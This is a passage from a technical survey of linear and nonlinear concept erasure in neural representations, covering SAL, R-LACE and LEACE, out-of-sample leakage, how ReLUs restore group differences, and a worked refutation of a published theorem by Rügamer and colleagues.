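Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, arrived at nearly the same map from covariances. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), starts with the matrix of covariances between the units and the attribute columns. A singular value decomposition of this matrix gives directions in the representation, ordered by how much they covary with the attribute, and SAL removes the first k directions. It can handle several attributes at once, or one with many categories.

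With a single 0/1 column, the table is just one vector,

s = Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ_B − μ_A),

where p is the share of people in group B. This vector points along the gap between the means, so SAL with k = 1 is the same as mean projection.

If k is too small, some of the attribute remains, and if it is too large, SAL also removes directions that have no covariance with the attribute. In the GloVe test, removing one direction left gender accuracy at 100%, and removing two brought it to 50.2%. One direction should be enough for two groups. A likely cause is centring, since the derivation assumes that all the data have mean zero. If they don't, and each gender has its own column, the first direction mostly reflects the overall mean of the words, and only the second captures the difference between the genders. Leaving out the column of ones causes a similar problem in residualization.

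SAL is also much faster than INLP. Fitting it to the word vectors took 0.03 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for INLP, and fitting it to a collection of tweets took 0.37 seconds, compared with 100 minutes. SAL also works when few attribute labels are available. Shao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative sentiment on 100,000 tweets, only 5,000 of which were labeled with the author's ethnic group. With the groups evenly balanced, accuracy stayed at 0.76 after SAL but fell to 0.57 after INLP (guessing gives 0.5).

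Even a well-chosen projection can degrade a classifier trained on the original representations, so most of these teams retrain the classifier afterward. Where retraining is impossible, Shao and colleagues suggest using the blend λP + (1 − λ)I, where P is the projection matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. A smaller λ degrades the classifier less, but whenever λ is below 1 the blend is invertible, so anyone who knows the blended matrix can recover the original representation.

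### Erasure as a game

Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) set the problem up as a contest between two players. One picks the weights θ of a linear predictor to make its loss small. The other picks a projection P, which may remove at most k dimensions, to make that loss large:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(Zᵢ, θᵀPxᵢ).

For squared error and centred data, the minimax game has an exact solution. The best projection removes the direction of the covariance vector s, which leaves the predictor with an error equal to the variance of Z, the same as the best constant guess. So for a binary attribute, mean projection, SAL and the minimax game all remove the same direction. With squared error, INLP's first direction is Σ⁻¹s, which is parallel to s only in special cases.

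For logistic regression they found no such formula. Ordinary optimization can get stuck because projection matrices do not form a convex set (the average of two projections is usually not a projection). Their algorithm, R-LACE, therefore searches a larger set that includes all such averages. It alternates between improving the predictor and improving P, and after each change to P it moves P back to the nearest point in that larger set.

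In a test on short biographies represented by the language model BERT, a linear classifier could identify the subject's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction with R-LACE reduced this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% accuracy of always guessing the more common gender. One round of INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP needed about 100 rounds to match R-LACE, and this reduced accuracy at predicting the person's occupation much more than R-LACE did. These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier idea that gender is spread across hundreds of directions.

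### The LEACE theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) explains why one direction is enough. It proves that linear guardedness, equal group means, and zero covariance between every unit and Z are equivalent.

The proof that equal means give linear guardedness relies on Jensen's inequality, the fact that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average input. For example, the squares of 1 and 3 average 5, while the square of their average is 4.

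Take any linear predictor b + Wx and any loss L that is convex in the prediction. Within the group Z = z, Jensen's inequality gives

E[L(b + Wx, z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + W·E[x | Z = z], z).

By assumption, the group mean on the right is μ whatever z is, so the right-hand side equals L(b + Wμ, z). Averaging over the groups then gives

E[L(b + Wx, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + Wμ, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss from always predicting b + Wμ. So for each linear predictor, some constant prediction does at least as well.

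The four-person example, with residuals −1, 1, −2 and 2, illustrates this. If a probe predicts 0.5 + cr for a person with residual r, its mean squared error is 0.25 + 2.5c². This error is smallest when c = 0, so the best probe predicts 0.5 for everyone.

For the other direction, suppose that no linear predictor beats the best constant guess under logistic loss. That guess predicts p, the share of group B, for everyone. Changing any weight slightly cannot reduce the loss, so the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is zero. For logistic loss, that slope is E[(p − Z)x], which equals −Cov(x, Z), so the covariance is zero. Because Cov(x, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ_B − μ_A), the means are equal. Belrose and colleagues prove the same result for any number of groups.

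Linear guardedness covers only convex losses, and accuracy is not one. Suppose one unit has values −1, −1, −1 and 3 for the four people in group A, and 1, 1, 1 and −3 for the four in group B. Both groups average zero, so the unit is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "positive means group B" is right for six of the eight people. A probe trained with logistic or squared loss wouldn't find this rule, because its best solution is to predict the same value for everyone, but someone searching directly for a good threshold would.

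Such cases need outliers that pull the means together, and Haghighatkhah and colleagues had identified these as the weakness of mean projection. They proposed replacing each group's mean with its Tukey median, a central point with many of the group's points on every side, and proved that the resulting projection forces close to the largest possible number of errors in the worst case. But computing a Tukey median is very slow in hundreds of dimensions, so they recommended mean projection in practice.

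The theorem also gives a simple test for any eraser. Applying a map Px + b changes the covariance with the attribute to

Cov(Px + b, Z) = P·Cov(x, Z) = Ps.

The result is therefore linearly guarded exactly when Ps = 0. Mean projection satisfies this condition by construction, and so does SAL if k is high enough. INLP satisfies it only once s is a linear combination of the directions it has removed.

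### Whitening, projecting, unwhitening

Many matrices satisfy Ps = 0, including the one that sets everything to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the map that satisfies it with the smallest mean squared change, E‖Px + b − x‖². Belrose and colleagues derive it in three steps:

1. Whiten the data: y = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). The new coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Their covariance with the attribute is t = Σ^(−1/2)s.
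2. Project out t at right angles: y′ = y − t(tᵀy)/(tᵀt).
3. Unwhiten: multiply y′ by Σ^(1/2) and add μ back.

Since Σ^(1/2)t = s and tᵀt = sᵀΣ⁻¹s, the three steps combine into

r(x) = x − s · sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s).

If some units are exact combinations of others, Σ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.

The optimal correction is easy to see in whitened coordinates. Each original unit is a weighted sum of these coordinates, and we can choose them so that only one covaries with Z. The corrected unit must give that coordinate zero weight. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change in the unit is the sum of the squared changes in its weights. The smallest correction therefore sets that one weight to zero and leaves the others unchanged. This argument applies to each unit separately, so LEACE is also optimal if some units matter more than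 others.

Up to a constant, sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) is the score that a linear regression would use to predict the attribute from the representation. LEACE calculates this score for each person and moves their representation along s in proportion to it. Residualization also moves representations along s, but by an amount that depends on each person's true group. LEACE in effect replaces the true group with a linear estimate of it, scaled so that the covariance is zero.

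For the two-unit layer, μ = 0 and

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], s = (½, 0).

Then sᵀΣ⁻¹ = (½, −½) and sᵀΣ⁻¹s = ¼, so

r(x) = (x₁, x₂) − (½, 0) · ½(x₁ − x₂)/¼ = (x₁, x₂) − (x₁ − x₂, 0) = (x₂, x₂).

The table compares this with the other methods. It uses linear regression as INLP's classifier.

| | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second | Mean squared change | Gap between means |
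|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−2, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (2, 1) | – | (2, 0) |
| INLP, one round | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 3 | (0, 0) |
| Mean projection | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 2 | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 0) |

### Why a slanted projection disturbs less

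Mean projection is orthogonal, so it moves each point at right angles onto the set of vectors perpendicular to s. LEACE is an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant. A perpendicular move is the shortest way to reach a given line or plane, but linear guardedness doesn't fix which one the points must land on. It only requires that s goes to zero, and LEACE uses a line or plane that is closer to the data on average.

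In the example, the first unit is the sum of a group part, −1 or 1, and a part identical to the second unit. Mean projection sets the first unit to zero, which removes both parts. LEACE instead replaces the first unit with its best linear prediction from the second unit, which carries no information about the group. This reduces the mean squared change from 2 to 1.

The original four people benefit in the same way if their layer gets a second unit with values 2, 4, 1 and 5, which average 3 in both groups. LEACE then changes the first unit's values from 1, 3, 3 and 7 to 2.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 5.5. Regression on the centred attribute gave the same numbers but required knowing everyone's group. The results match exactly only because the two units are perfectly correlated within each group. If the units were uncorrelated, LEACE would set the first unit to its average, 3.5, for all four people. Belrose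 and colleagues also proved that when the attribute is known, residualization with the mean added back disturbs the representation less than any other correction, so LEACE can at best equal it.

How much the slant matters depends on the model that takes the result as input. The outputs (0, x₂) and (x₂, x₂) contain the same information. As He and colleagues note, projections that send the same direction to zero lead to identical predictions when an unregularized linear model is retrained on their outputs to the optimum. LEACE's advantage over mean projection should therefore show up mainly when the later layers stay frozen or the new classifier is regularized. For instance, when Belrose and colleagues erased grammatical categories from every layer of frozen language models, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models.

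An oblique projection can make vectors longer. In the table, for example, it moves the person at (0, 1) to (1, 1). In some of the language models, this growth built up until the network produced invalid outputs. Orthogonal projections never lengthen a vector, so the team blended the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal one whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The blend still satisfies Ps = 0, because both matrices do.

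On the BERT biographies, LEACE removed one direction, after which a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close, but took about a hundred times as long. For an attribute with k groups, s becomes a matrix with k columns, and LEACE removes at most k − 1 directions. To erase 18 grammatical categories from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 of the model's 768, and a classifier could still do better than guessing. LEACE also accepts a continuous attribute such as age, but the guarantee then covers only predictors that minimize squared error.

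*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out that linear information can now be erased with a formula, so there is no need to train an eraser for it. More recent variants change the goal. SPLINCE also preserves the representation's covariance with the task label, and task-conditional LEACE closes the gap between groups separately among people who share a label.

### New people

All these guarantees are exact only for the people whose data were used to fit the map. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) makes this explicit by defining guardedness on a dataset as well as on a population. The map sends the *estimated* covariance vector to zero, but the true vector in the wider population will point in a slightly different direction. Any part of the true vector outside the estimated direction remains after erasure.

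The size of that part depends on the number of units, d, and the number of people used for fitting, n. In whitened coordinates, every unit has variance 1. If the two groups have n_A and n_B people, the estimated gap between their means has an error variance of about 1/n_A + 1/n_B in each unit. The errors point in all directions, and the eraser can absorb only those along the one direction it removes. The squared length of the remaining gap is therefore roughly

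(d − 1)(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

For groups of equal size, this is about 4d/n. He and colleagues derive the same dependence on d/n. They also show that the size of the original gap hardly matters when it is large compared with the estimation error, so an attribute that was very easy to predict leaves about as much behind as a moderately easy one.

The leftover difference between the groups can be substantial. With 768 units and 10,000 people in two equal groups, the formula gives 0.31, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations along the worst direction. If each group's values along that direction follow a bell curve, an attacker who knew the direction would reach an AUROC of about 0.65. With 100,000 people, the AUROC falls to 0.55. If only 1,000 of the original 10,000 people belong to group B, it rises to 0.74. A real attacker would usually do less well, because they have to estimate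 the direction from limited data.

An eraser needs testing on people whose data was not used to fit it. On the fitting data, a linear probe trained to the optimum with logistic loss gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 by construction. He and colleagues point out that this result does not show how well the eraser works on new data.

More data reduces the sampling error, but only if the new people come from the same population as the old. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) list this as an assumption of their method, and it applies equally to the other methods. If a second hospital uses different scanners or treats different patients, its groups may differ along another direction. A map fitted at the first hospital would then leave part of that difference in place, however many patients it was fitted on.

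## What a ReLU does to a corrected layer

Residualization gives the two people in group A values of −1 and 1 and the two in group B values of −2 and 2, so each group averages zero. If a ReLU comes next, it replaces the negative values with zeros. Group A's outputs are then 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and group B's are 0 and 2, which average 1, so the outputs again contain linear information about the group. A linear probe on them has a mean squared error of 0.23, compared with 0.25 for guessing, and an AUROC of 0.625. Before any correction, a probe on the unit had an error of 0.13 and an AUROC of 0.875. The correction therefore still reduces what a linear probe can recover after the ReLU, but it no longer guarantees that the probe can recover nothing.

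To see where the gap comes from, split the ReLU into two parts:

ReLU(a) = (a + |a|)/2.

In a group whose corrected values average zero, the a term in this formula also averages zero, so the group's mean output is half the average distance of its corrected values from zero. That distance is 1 in group A and 2 in group B, which gives the new means of 0.5 and 1. Residualization shifts every value in a group by the same amount, so it cannot change how far the values lie from their own average. Unless the two groups' average distances happen to match, a ReLU makes their means differ.

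Linear erasure has the same weakness because it also equalizes only the means. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that after LEACE erased the background type from one layer of an image network, linear probes could recover it within two layers.

The next layer can even make the group easier to identify than it was before the correction. Suppose two of its units receive the corrected value, the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of −1. After the ReLU, the first unit's outputs for the four people are 0, 1, 0 and 2, and the second's are 1, 0, 2 and 0. The two outputs sum to 1, 1, 2 and 2, so a linear probe can identify everyone's group. No probe could do this with the original unit, because one person from each group had the value 3. Residualization separated those two people by subtracting 2 from one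 and 5 from the other, which added information about the attribute to the corrected values. A linear eraser can't add information this way, because it applies the same map to everyone.

### How the gap depends on spread and mean

Real units have thousands of values, and a bell curve is a convenient model for them. If a group's pre-activations are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, their average after the ReLU is

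σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ.

The mean output of the ReLU is 0.40 when σ = 1 and 0.80 when σ = 2. Two groups whose inputs have the same mean but different spreads therefore have different mean outputs.

The gap also depends on where the common mean lies. For a mean of m and a standard deviation of σ, the average output is mΦ(m/σ) + σφ(m/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table applies this formula to a group A with σ = 1 and a group B with σ = 2.

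| Common mean before the ReLU | Share of A above zero | Share of B above zero | Mean output, A | Mean output, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 16% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 98% | 84% | 2.01 | 2.17 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 4.00 | 4.02 | 0.02 |

As σ grows, the average output rises at a rate of φ(m/σ), which is highest at m = 0. For any two spreads, the gap between the groups' average outputs is therefore widest when their common mean is zero, which is where a regression with an intercept puts it. Adding the overall mean back can help. In the four-person example, that gives 2.5, 4.5, 1.5 and 5.5, which all pass through the ReLU unchanged, so both groups keep their mean of 3.5. But a unit that is positive for everyone is linear, because the ReLU never changes its value.

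A unit that is mostly off is not much safer than one centred on zero. At a mean of −2, the gap between the groups is only 0.16, but the outputs also vary less, so the gap is still about 0.42 within-group standard deviations, compared with 0.43 at a mean of zero.

When both groups have a mean of zero, the output of one such unit separates the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.55. But a linear probe can add up the outputs of many units. If 25 units behave like this one and vary independently within each group, the sum of their outputs gives an AUROC of about 0.94. Units in a real layer are correlated, so the probe would need more of them to reach that figure.

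### Correcting the output instead of the input

Rügamer and colleagues tried to extend the correction to models with activation functions. They start by asking what a successful correction would mean once the model is no longer linear. Their definition involves three parts, which share one activation function g:

- a **prediction model**, ŷ = g(Hγ), which predicts an outcome y from the features in H, with weights γ;
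- a **correction**, which replaces the predictions ŷ with corrected predictions ŷᶜ;
- an **evaluation model**, g(Xβ), which tries to reproduce ŷᶜ from the protected attributes in X.

The correction succeeds if the best-fitting β is zero, apart from the intercept. The evaluation model estimates the prediction from the attribute, which is the reverse of what a probe does. For a linear model and a single attribute, the direction does not matter because both versions test whether the group means are equal.

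The main case is logistic regression, where g is the sigmoid function, g(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which converts a score to a probability. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, groups with equal mean scores can have different mean probabilities. Suppose a classifier adds a bias of 2 to the four corrected values. The scores are then 1 and 3 in group A and 0 and 4 in group B, so both groups have a mean score of 2. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95 in group A, which average 0.84, and 0.50 and 0.98 in group B, which average 0.74. A logistic evaluation model with an intercept reproduces these two averages exactly, and its coefficient for membership in group B is −0.62.

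The simplest remedy is to residualize the probabilities themselves. In Lemma 3, Rügamer and colleagues prove that

ŷᶜ = (I − P)ŷ + g(0)·1

gives β = 0, where P is the projection onto the columns of X and 1 is a column of ones. The proof is short. For logistic regression, the slope of the loss with respect to β is Xᵀ(g(Xβ) − ŷᶜ). At β = 0 every fitted value is g(0), which cancels the constant in ŷᶜ and leaves −Xᵀ(I − P)ŷ, which is zero. Because the loss is convex, a point with zero slope is the best fit. The same argument works for Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, and for other members of that family.

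The lemma omits the intercept for readability. For group data, X must include a column of ones, as in ordinary residualization, and the average prediction replaces g(0).

With the intercept included, the four predictions become 0.68, 0.90, 0.55 and 1.03. Both groups now average 0.79, but 1.03 is not a valid probability and a sigmoid can't output it, so no set of classifier weights can be derived from the corrected predictions.

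Corollary 4 avoids this problem by imposing the condition while the classifier trains. It looks for the weights γ that minimize the usual loss, subject to

‖(X − X̄)ᵀ g(Hγ)‖² = 0,

where X̄ contains the column averages of X. In other words, each attribute must have zero covariance with the predicted probability. For two groups, this means that the average probabilities must match. As with linear erasure, nobody has to know a new patient's attributes, but the match is exact only for the people in the training data.

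The constraint is hard to satisfy in practice because the probabilities depend on the weights through a curve. Rügamer and colleagues use a method that adjusts two things at once. Call the squared violation V. Gradient descent changes γ to reduce

loss + λV + (ζ/2)V²,

where ζ is a fixed number, 1 by default. Meanwhile λ grows by an amount proportional to V after each step. As long as the constraint fails, the price of violating it keeps going up.

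The method also needs more features than attributes. If the original four-person unit is the only feature, the only solution is a weight of zero. Group B's values of 3 and 7 are at least as high as group A's 1 and 3, so any other weight would give the groups different average probabilities. With several units, the classifier can use one to offset the group difference from another.

### Results on X-rays, faces and benchmark data

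Rügamer and colleagues tested the difference between scores and probabilities on Google's chest X-ray embeddings, using the same training scans as Weber and colleagues. They compressed each embedding to 111 numbers, which retained 98% of the variance, and used a logistic regression to predict fluid around the lungs. The evaluation model's coefficient for age was 2.237 without correction, 0.453 after ordinary residualization of the embeddings, and −0.011 after the constrained fit.

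Residualization removed about four fifths of the coefficient. Weber and colleagues found coefficients of exactly zero after the same kind of correction, but the two results are compatible because they looked at the scores before the sigmoid. If a hospital uses the probability itself in a report or a further calculation, zero association with the pre-sigmoid score isn't enough. The constrained fit also raised the AUROC by 0.02, so removing the attributes did not hurt performance here.

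The results were similar on photographs of faces. A network classified the sex of the person shown, and the correction was meant to make its predictions unrelated to race and age. Before the correction, the coefficients for four racial groups, relative to Asian faces, ranged from −0.315 to −0.620. Afterward, all were within 0.009 of zero. The AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.826.

The results on census data are less consistent. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, using education, working hours and similar inputs. Before the correction, being male multiplied the predicted odds by 2.90. The correction reduced the coefficient for being male to zero and the coefficient for White people from 0.522 to 0.005, but the coefficient for the race category "Other" only moved from −0.165 to −0.131.

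The form of the constraint may explain this. The constraint squares each group's covariance with the predictions, which is p(1 − p) times the gap between the group's mean prediction and everyone else's, where p is the group's share of the population. A gap between 1% of the population and everyone else therefore adds about 1/640 as much to the violation as an equal gap between two halves. An optimizer that stops when the violation is small can leave a small group almost uncorrected.

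The p-value of 0.609 for "Other" is little reassurance, because a standard logistic regression calculates p-values as if each response were a random yes or no. Predicted probabilities vary much less than that, so the p-values tend to be too high. The size of the coefficient is the better guide.

Rügamer and colleagues measured how much the correction reduces prediction quality on four standard fairness datasets. The last dataset has a numerical outcome, so its figures are root mean squared errors, where lower is better.

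| Data | People | Measure | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 30,162 | accuracy | 0.854 | 0.833 |
| Bank (marketing) | 40,195 | accuracy | 0.899 | 0.887 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 5,855 | accuracy | 0.739 | 0.724 |
| Health and retirement | 38,653 | error | 0.750 | 0.789 |

The largest loss of accuracy is 2.1 percentage points, for income. The error on the health data rises by about 5%. Some loss is unsurprising because most of these models also took the protected attributes as inputs.

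Rügamer and colleagues also ran four existing fairness methods on the same data. All four left significant associations between the attributes and the predictions, while the constrained fit left almost none. The comparison favors the constrained fit because the other methods pursue different goals and the team set those methods' permitted unfairness to 0.05. A setting of zero would have required an infinite penalty. The team says the result does not make the other methods unfair.

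As a further check, they replaced the evaluation model with a random forest, which can detect nonlinear patterns, and found a significant association only in the bank data. This test is limited because the forest still takes the attributes as inputs. If the only attribute is membership in one of two groups, the forest can only estimate two averages, which a linear model does equally well. The forest can find more than a linear model only when there are several attributes to combine or a numerical one such as age. The test does not show whether a nonlinear probe could infer a person's group from the predictions.

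### A theorem about ReLUs that does not hold

The constrained fit corrects a model's final predictions. For layers inside a network, Rügamer and colleagues propose a much simpler method: project the pre-activations across people, then apply the ReLU as usual. According to their Theorem 5, this is sufficient if the evaluation model also ends in a ReLU and minimizes squared error. Corollary 7 extends the claim to whole layers. If the corollary were true, a single projection before the activation function would correct the outputs after it.

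The four-person example contradicts the theorem. Let X be −1 for group A and 1 for group B, and let a be the corrected pre-activations. The evaluation model predicts ReLU(βX), and we want the β that best fits the outputs ReLU(a).

| | A, first | A, second | B, first | B, second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| a × X | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
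| ReLU(a) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| ReLU(βX) with β = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error with β = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Squared error with β = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The products a × X add up to zero, so the pre-activations satisfy the theorem's condition, but β = 0 does not minimize the error. For positive β, the total error is 5 − 4β + 2β², which falls from 5 at β = 0 to its minimum of 3 at β = 1. For a negative β of size b, the total error is 5 − 2b + 2b², which never goes below 4.5. The best coefficient is therefore 1, and any small step away from zero, in either direction, reduces the error.

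The theorem still doesn't hold if the evaluation model has an intercept. The model can then match both group means, 0.5 and 1, with an intercept of 0.75 and a coefficient of 0.25. This coefficient is smaller than the one without an intercept, but it still isn't zero.

The mistake is in the signs of one expansion. The proof begins correctly by multiplying out the squared error, which gives

‖ReLU(a)‖² − 2·ReLU(a)ᵀReLU(Xβ) + ‖ReLU(Xβ)‖².

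If the middle term were zero for every β, then β = 0 would indeed be the best choice, because any other value could only increase the last term. To show that the middle term is zero, the proof writes the product of two numbers a and b as

ReLU(a)ReLU(b) + ReLU(−a)ReLU(b) + ReLU(a)ReLU(−b) + ReLU(−a)ReLU(−b).

None of these four terms can be negative. The next step in the proof is that if the products ab sum to zero across people, all the terms must be zero.

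But this sum equals |a||b|, not ab. For a = 1 and b = −1, the product is −1 and the sum is 1. Since a = ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a), the two middle terms should have minus signs. Positive and negative terms can then cancel, as they do in the example. With X in place of b, the four terms, each summed across people, are 2, 2, 1 and 1. The correct signs give 2 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 0, as they should, while the published signs give 6. The term that the proof needs to be zero is 2.

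The damage also occurs in ordinary cases. If anyone with a nonzero value of X has a positive output, some small nonzero β reduces the error. So zero can be the best coefficient only if the unit outputs zero for all those people and therefore carries no information about them. Corollary 7 relies on the same expansion and fails in the same way. As of January 2026, the official proceedings record for Rügamer and colleagues listed no erratum.

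Lemma 3 and Corollary 4 don't use the expansion, so the results for X-rays, faces and the benchmark data still hold. In the experiment that does rely on Corollary 7, a network used a short description of each film to predict how many votes the film had received. The team removed the genders of the lead actor and the director from the network's word embeddings. Before the correction, both genders had highly significant associations with the predictions. Afterward, the p-values were 0.993 and 1.0, and the prediction error was about 1% higher.

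No theorem explains that outcome, because the projection is followed by a recurrent layer, which processes the words in sequence, and then by several layers with ReLUs. The outcome is only weak evidence that projecting before a ReLU works in general, because a network that gave almost the same prediction for every film would produce p-values just as close to 1.

### Projecting before or after the activation

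Projecting the outputs of the activation function, instead of its inputs, gives an exact guarantee that a linear evaluation model cannot predict the protected attribute from the corrected layer. Corollary 6 establishes this for layers of any shape, including the grids of numbers that convolutional layers produce. The proof applies the ordinary algebra of residualization to each number in the layer separately. In the example, the ReLU outputs 0, 1, 0 and 2 become −0.5, 0.5, −1 and 1, and both groups average zero again.

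A correction meant to protect a linear output layer therefore belongs after the last ReLU. The same applies to embeddings that a hospital releases for others to train linear models on.

If another hidden layer follows, the gap between the group means soon returns. Suppose a unit in that layer reads the corrected values with a weight of 1 and no bias. Its ReLU turns them into 0, 0.5, 0 and 1, so the group means are 0.25 and 0.5. The gap is half its previous size only because all the values are half as large. With a weight of 2, the outputs would again be exactly 0, 1, 0 and 2.

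Projecting after one ReLU is nearly the same as projecting before the next. Let H contain the outputs of a layer and W the weights of the next. Projecting H and then multiplying by W gives (I − P)HW, and so does multiplying first and projecting the result. The only difference is that projecting after the weights also removes the next layer's bias, provided that X includes the column of ones. The bias determines how far the values lie from zero, and therefore how large a gap the ReLU creates.

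The most important factor is whether the corrected values go into a linear model or an activation function. Shah and colleagues make this explicit in the penalty version of the correction, where the task loss depends on φ(z − Xβ). Here z is the layer before correction and φ is the nonlinear computation that follows.

Published networks place the correction layer both before and after ReLUs. Lu and colleagues allow it between any convolutional or fully connected layers. Vento and colleagues put it before the ReLUs in their network for synthetic images. In their brain-scan network, they put the original version after each ReLU in the fully connected part and after the final output layer. The two experiments differ in data, task and architecture, so comparing them can't show which position works better.

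Both teams also train the network with the correction in place, which the arithmetic for a fixed layer leaves out. Training can shrink a difference in spread between the groups if it hurts performance on the task, or enlarge it if it helps. That may be why Lu and colleagues could remove nearly all dependence on the attribute from their synthetic images even though the network contained ReLUs.

### The coloured digits

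Rügamer and colleagues tested a correction applied during training on handwritten 0s and 9s. In the 11,872 training images, every 0 was red and every 9 was green or blue. In the 1,989 test images, both digits were randomly green or blue. A network that relied only on color would classify every training image correctly but fail on the test images. The uncorrected network behaved roughly this way, with a test accuracy not much above 50%.

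The corrected network had an extra step that projected the color red out of its first convolutional layer. It scored higher on the test, so it had learned more about the shapes of the digits. The team also reports that red had no remaining influence on the corrected layer, but the projection guarantees this even for a network that has learned nothing, so the test accuracy is more informative.

The appendix shows that this experiment does not depend on the faulty corollary. The projection follows the first convolutional layer's ReLU and feeds into a second convolutional layer, which has its own ReLU. Corollary 6 covers a projection in this position, and a linear model applied to the projected layer could not detect red. But the second layer is not linear. Its convolution takes weighted sums of the corrected values and adds a bias, and its ReLU can then turn any difference in spread between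 red and other images back into a difference in means.

In this dataset, the network may have depended on its later ReLUs to tell the digits apart. Red and the digit 0 coincide perfectly in the training images, so a projection with an intercept that removes the average difference between red and not red also removes the one between 0s and 9s. A linear classifier reading the corrected layer could then do no better than guess the digit. A network that still learned to distinguish the digits must have used differences other than those in the means, which its later ReLUs made available. Without an intercept, the explanation could be simpler, because the projection could leave a difference between the means that even a linear classifier could use.

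## What nonlinear models recover, and nonlinear removal

After residualization, the two people in group A have values of −1 and 1, and the two in group B have −2 and 2. A linear probe learns nothing about group from these values, but their absolute value is always 1 in group A and 2 in group B. Two ReLU units can compute the absolute value, so even a very small neural network can identify everyone's group.

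Groups with equal means can differ in more than their spread. Suppose half of group A is at −1 and half at 1, while three quarters of group B are at 0 and the rest are divided equally between −2 and 2. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, but they share no values, so a model that can pick out the clusters classifies every point correctly.

Units can also reveal the attribute only in combination. Suppose the people in group A are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those in group B are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each unit on its own has the same values in both groups, but the product of the two is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Residualization and LEACE would change nothing in any of these examples, because the group means are already equal.

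The early evidence came from word embeddings. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg argued that the debiasing methods of the time hid gender bias without removing it. Words that leaned male or female before debiasing still lay close to words with the same leaning afterward.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, followed earlier work in using a test based on first names. It measures whether male names lie closer than female names to scientific fields, relative to artistic ones. Erasing gender lowered the score from 1.56 to about 0.74, which on its own would suggest that about half the problem was gone. Linear erasure did as well as nonlinear. But a neural network with one hidden layer could still tell male-associated from female-associated words with 97% accuracy.

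### Three tests of the same embeddings

He and colleagues applied LEACE to embeddings of about 162,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, using four general image networks. They erased attributes such as high cheekbones, which stand in for sensitive ones, and then tried to recover the erased attribute in three ways. The figures are averages over 85 combinations of task and attribute, and the ranges cover the four networks.

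| Test after LEACE | AUROC | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, photographs used to fit the eraser | 0.5 | whether the calculation is correct |
| Linear probe, new people | 0.538–0.554 | how well the linear correction carries over |
| Small neural network, new people | 0.863–0.903 | a minimum for what nonlinear models can recover |

The erasers guarantee the AUROC of 0.5 by construction, so it gives no evidence about privacy. The slightly higher scores on new people are about what sampling error would produce. With roughly 93,000 photographs to fit each eraser, 768 units and two equal groups, sampling error could raise the AUROC to about 0.55.

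The neural network's score proves that at least this much information survived. A larger network, or one trained on more data, might recover more. A score near 0.5 would not have proved that the information was gone, because another model might have recovered it. Most of the evidence that nonlinear erasers work is that some networks failed to recover the attribute, so its strength depends heavily on how good those networks were.

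### When a classifier's labels give the attribute away

An attribute can also leak through the predictions of an ordinary classifier. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* studies when this can happen with a linear classifier whose inputs have gone through linear erasure. The log-linear models in the title are logistic regression and softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to more than two labels.

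A linear classifier's yes-or-no label cannot leak the attribute if no rule that applies a cut-off to a linear score predicts the attribute better than a constant guess. Someone inferring the group from the label can either take yes to mean one group and no to mean the other, or ignore the label. The first option is a cut-off on a linear score, because the classifier produces its label that way, and the second is a constant guess. Under the condition, neither predicts the attribute better than a constant guess.

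Equal means do not guarantee that condition. In the four-person example, a classifier with a cut-off of 1.5 outputs yes only for the B person at 2, so half of group B and nobody in group A gets a yes, even though the unit it uses is linearly guarded. Guessing group B from a yes and group A from a no is correct for three of the four people.

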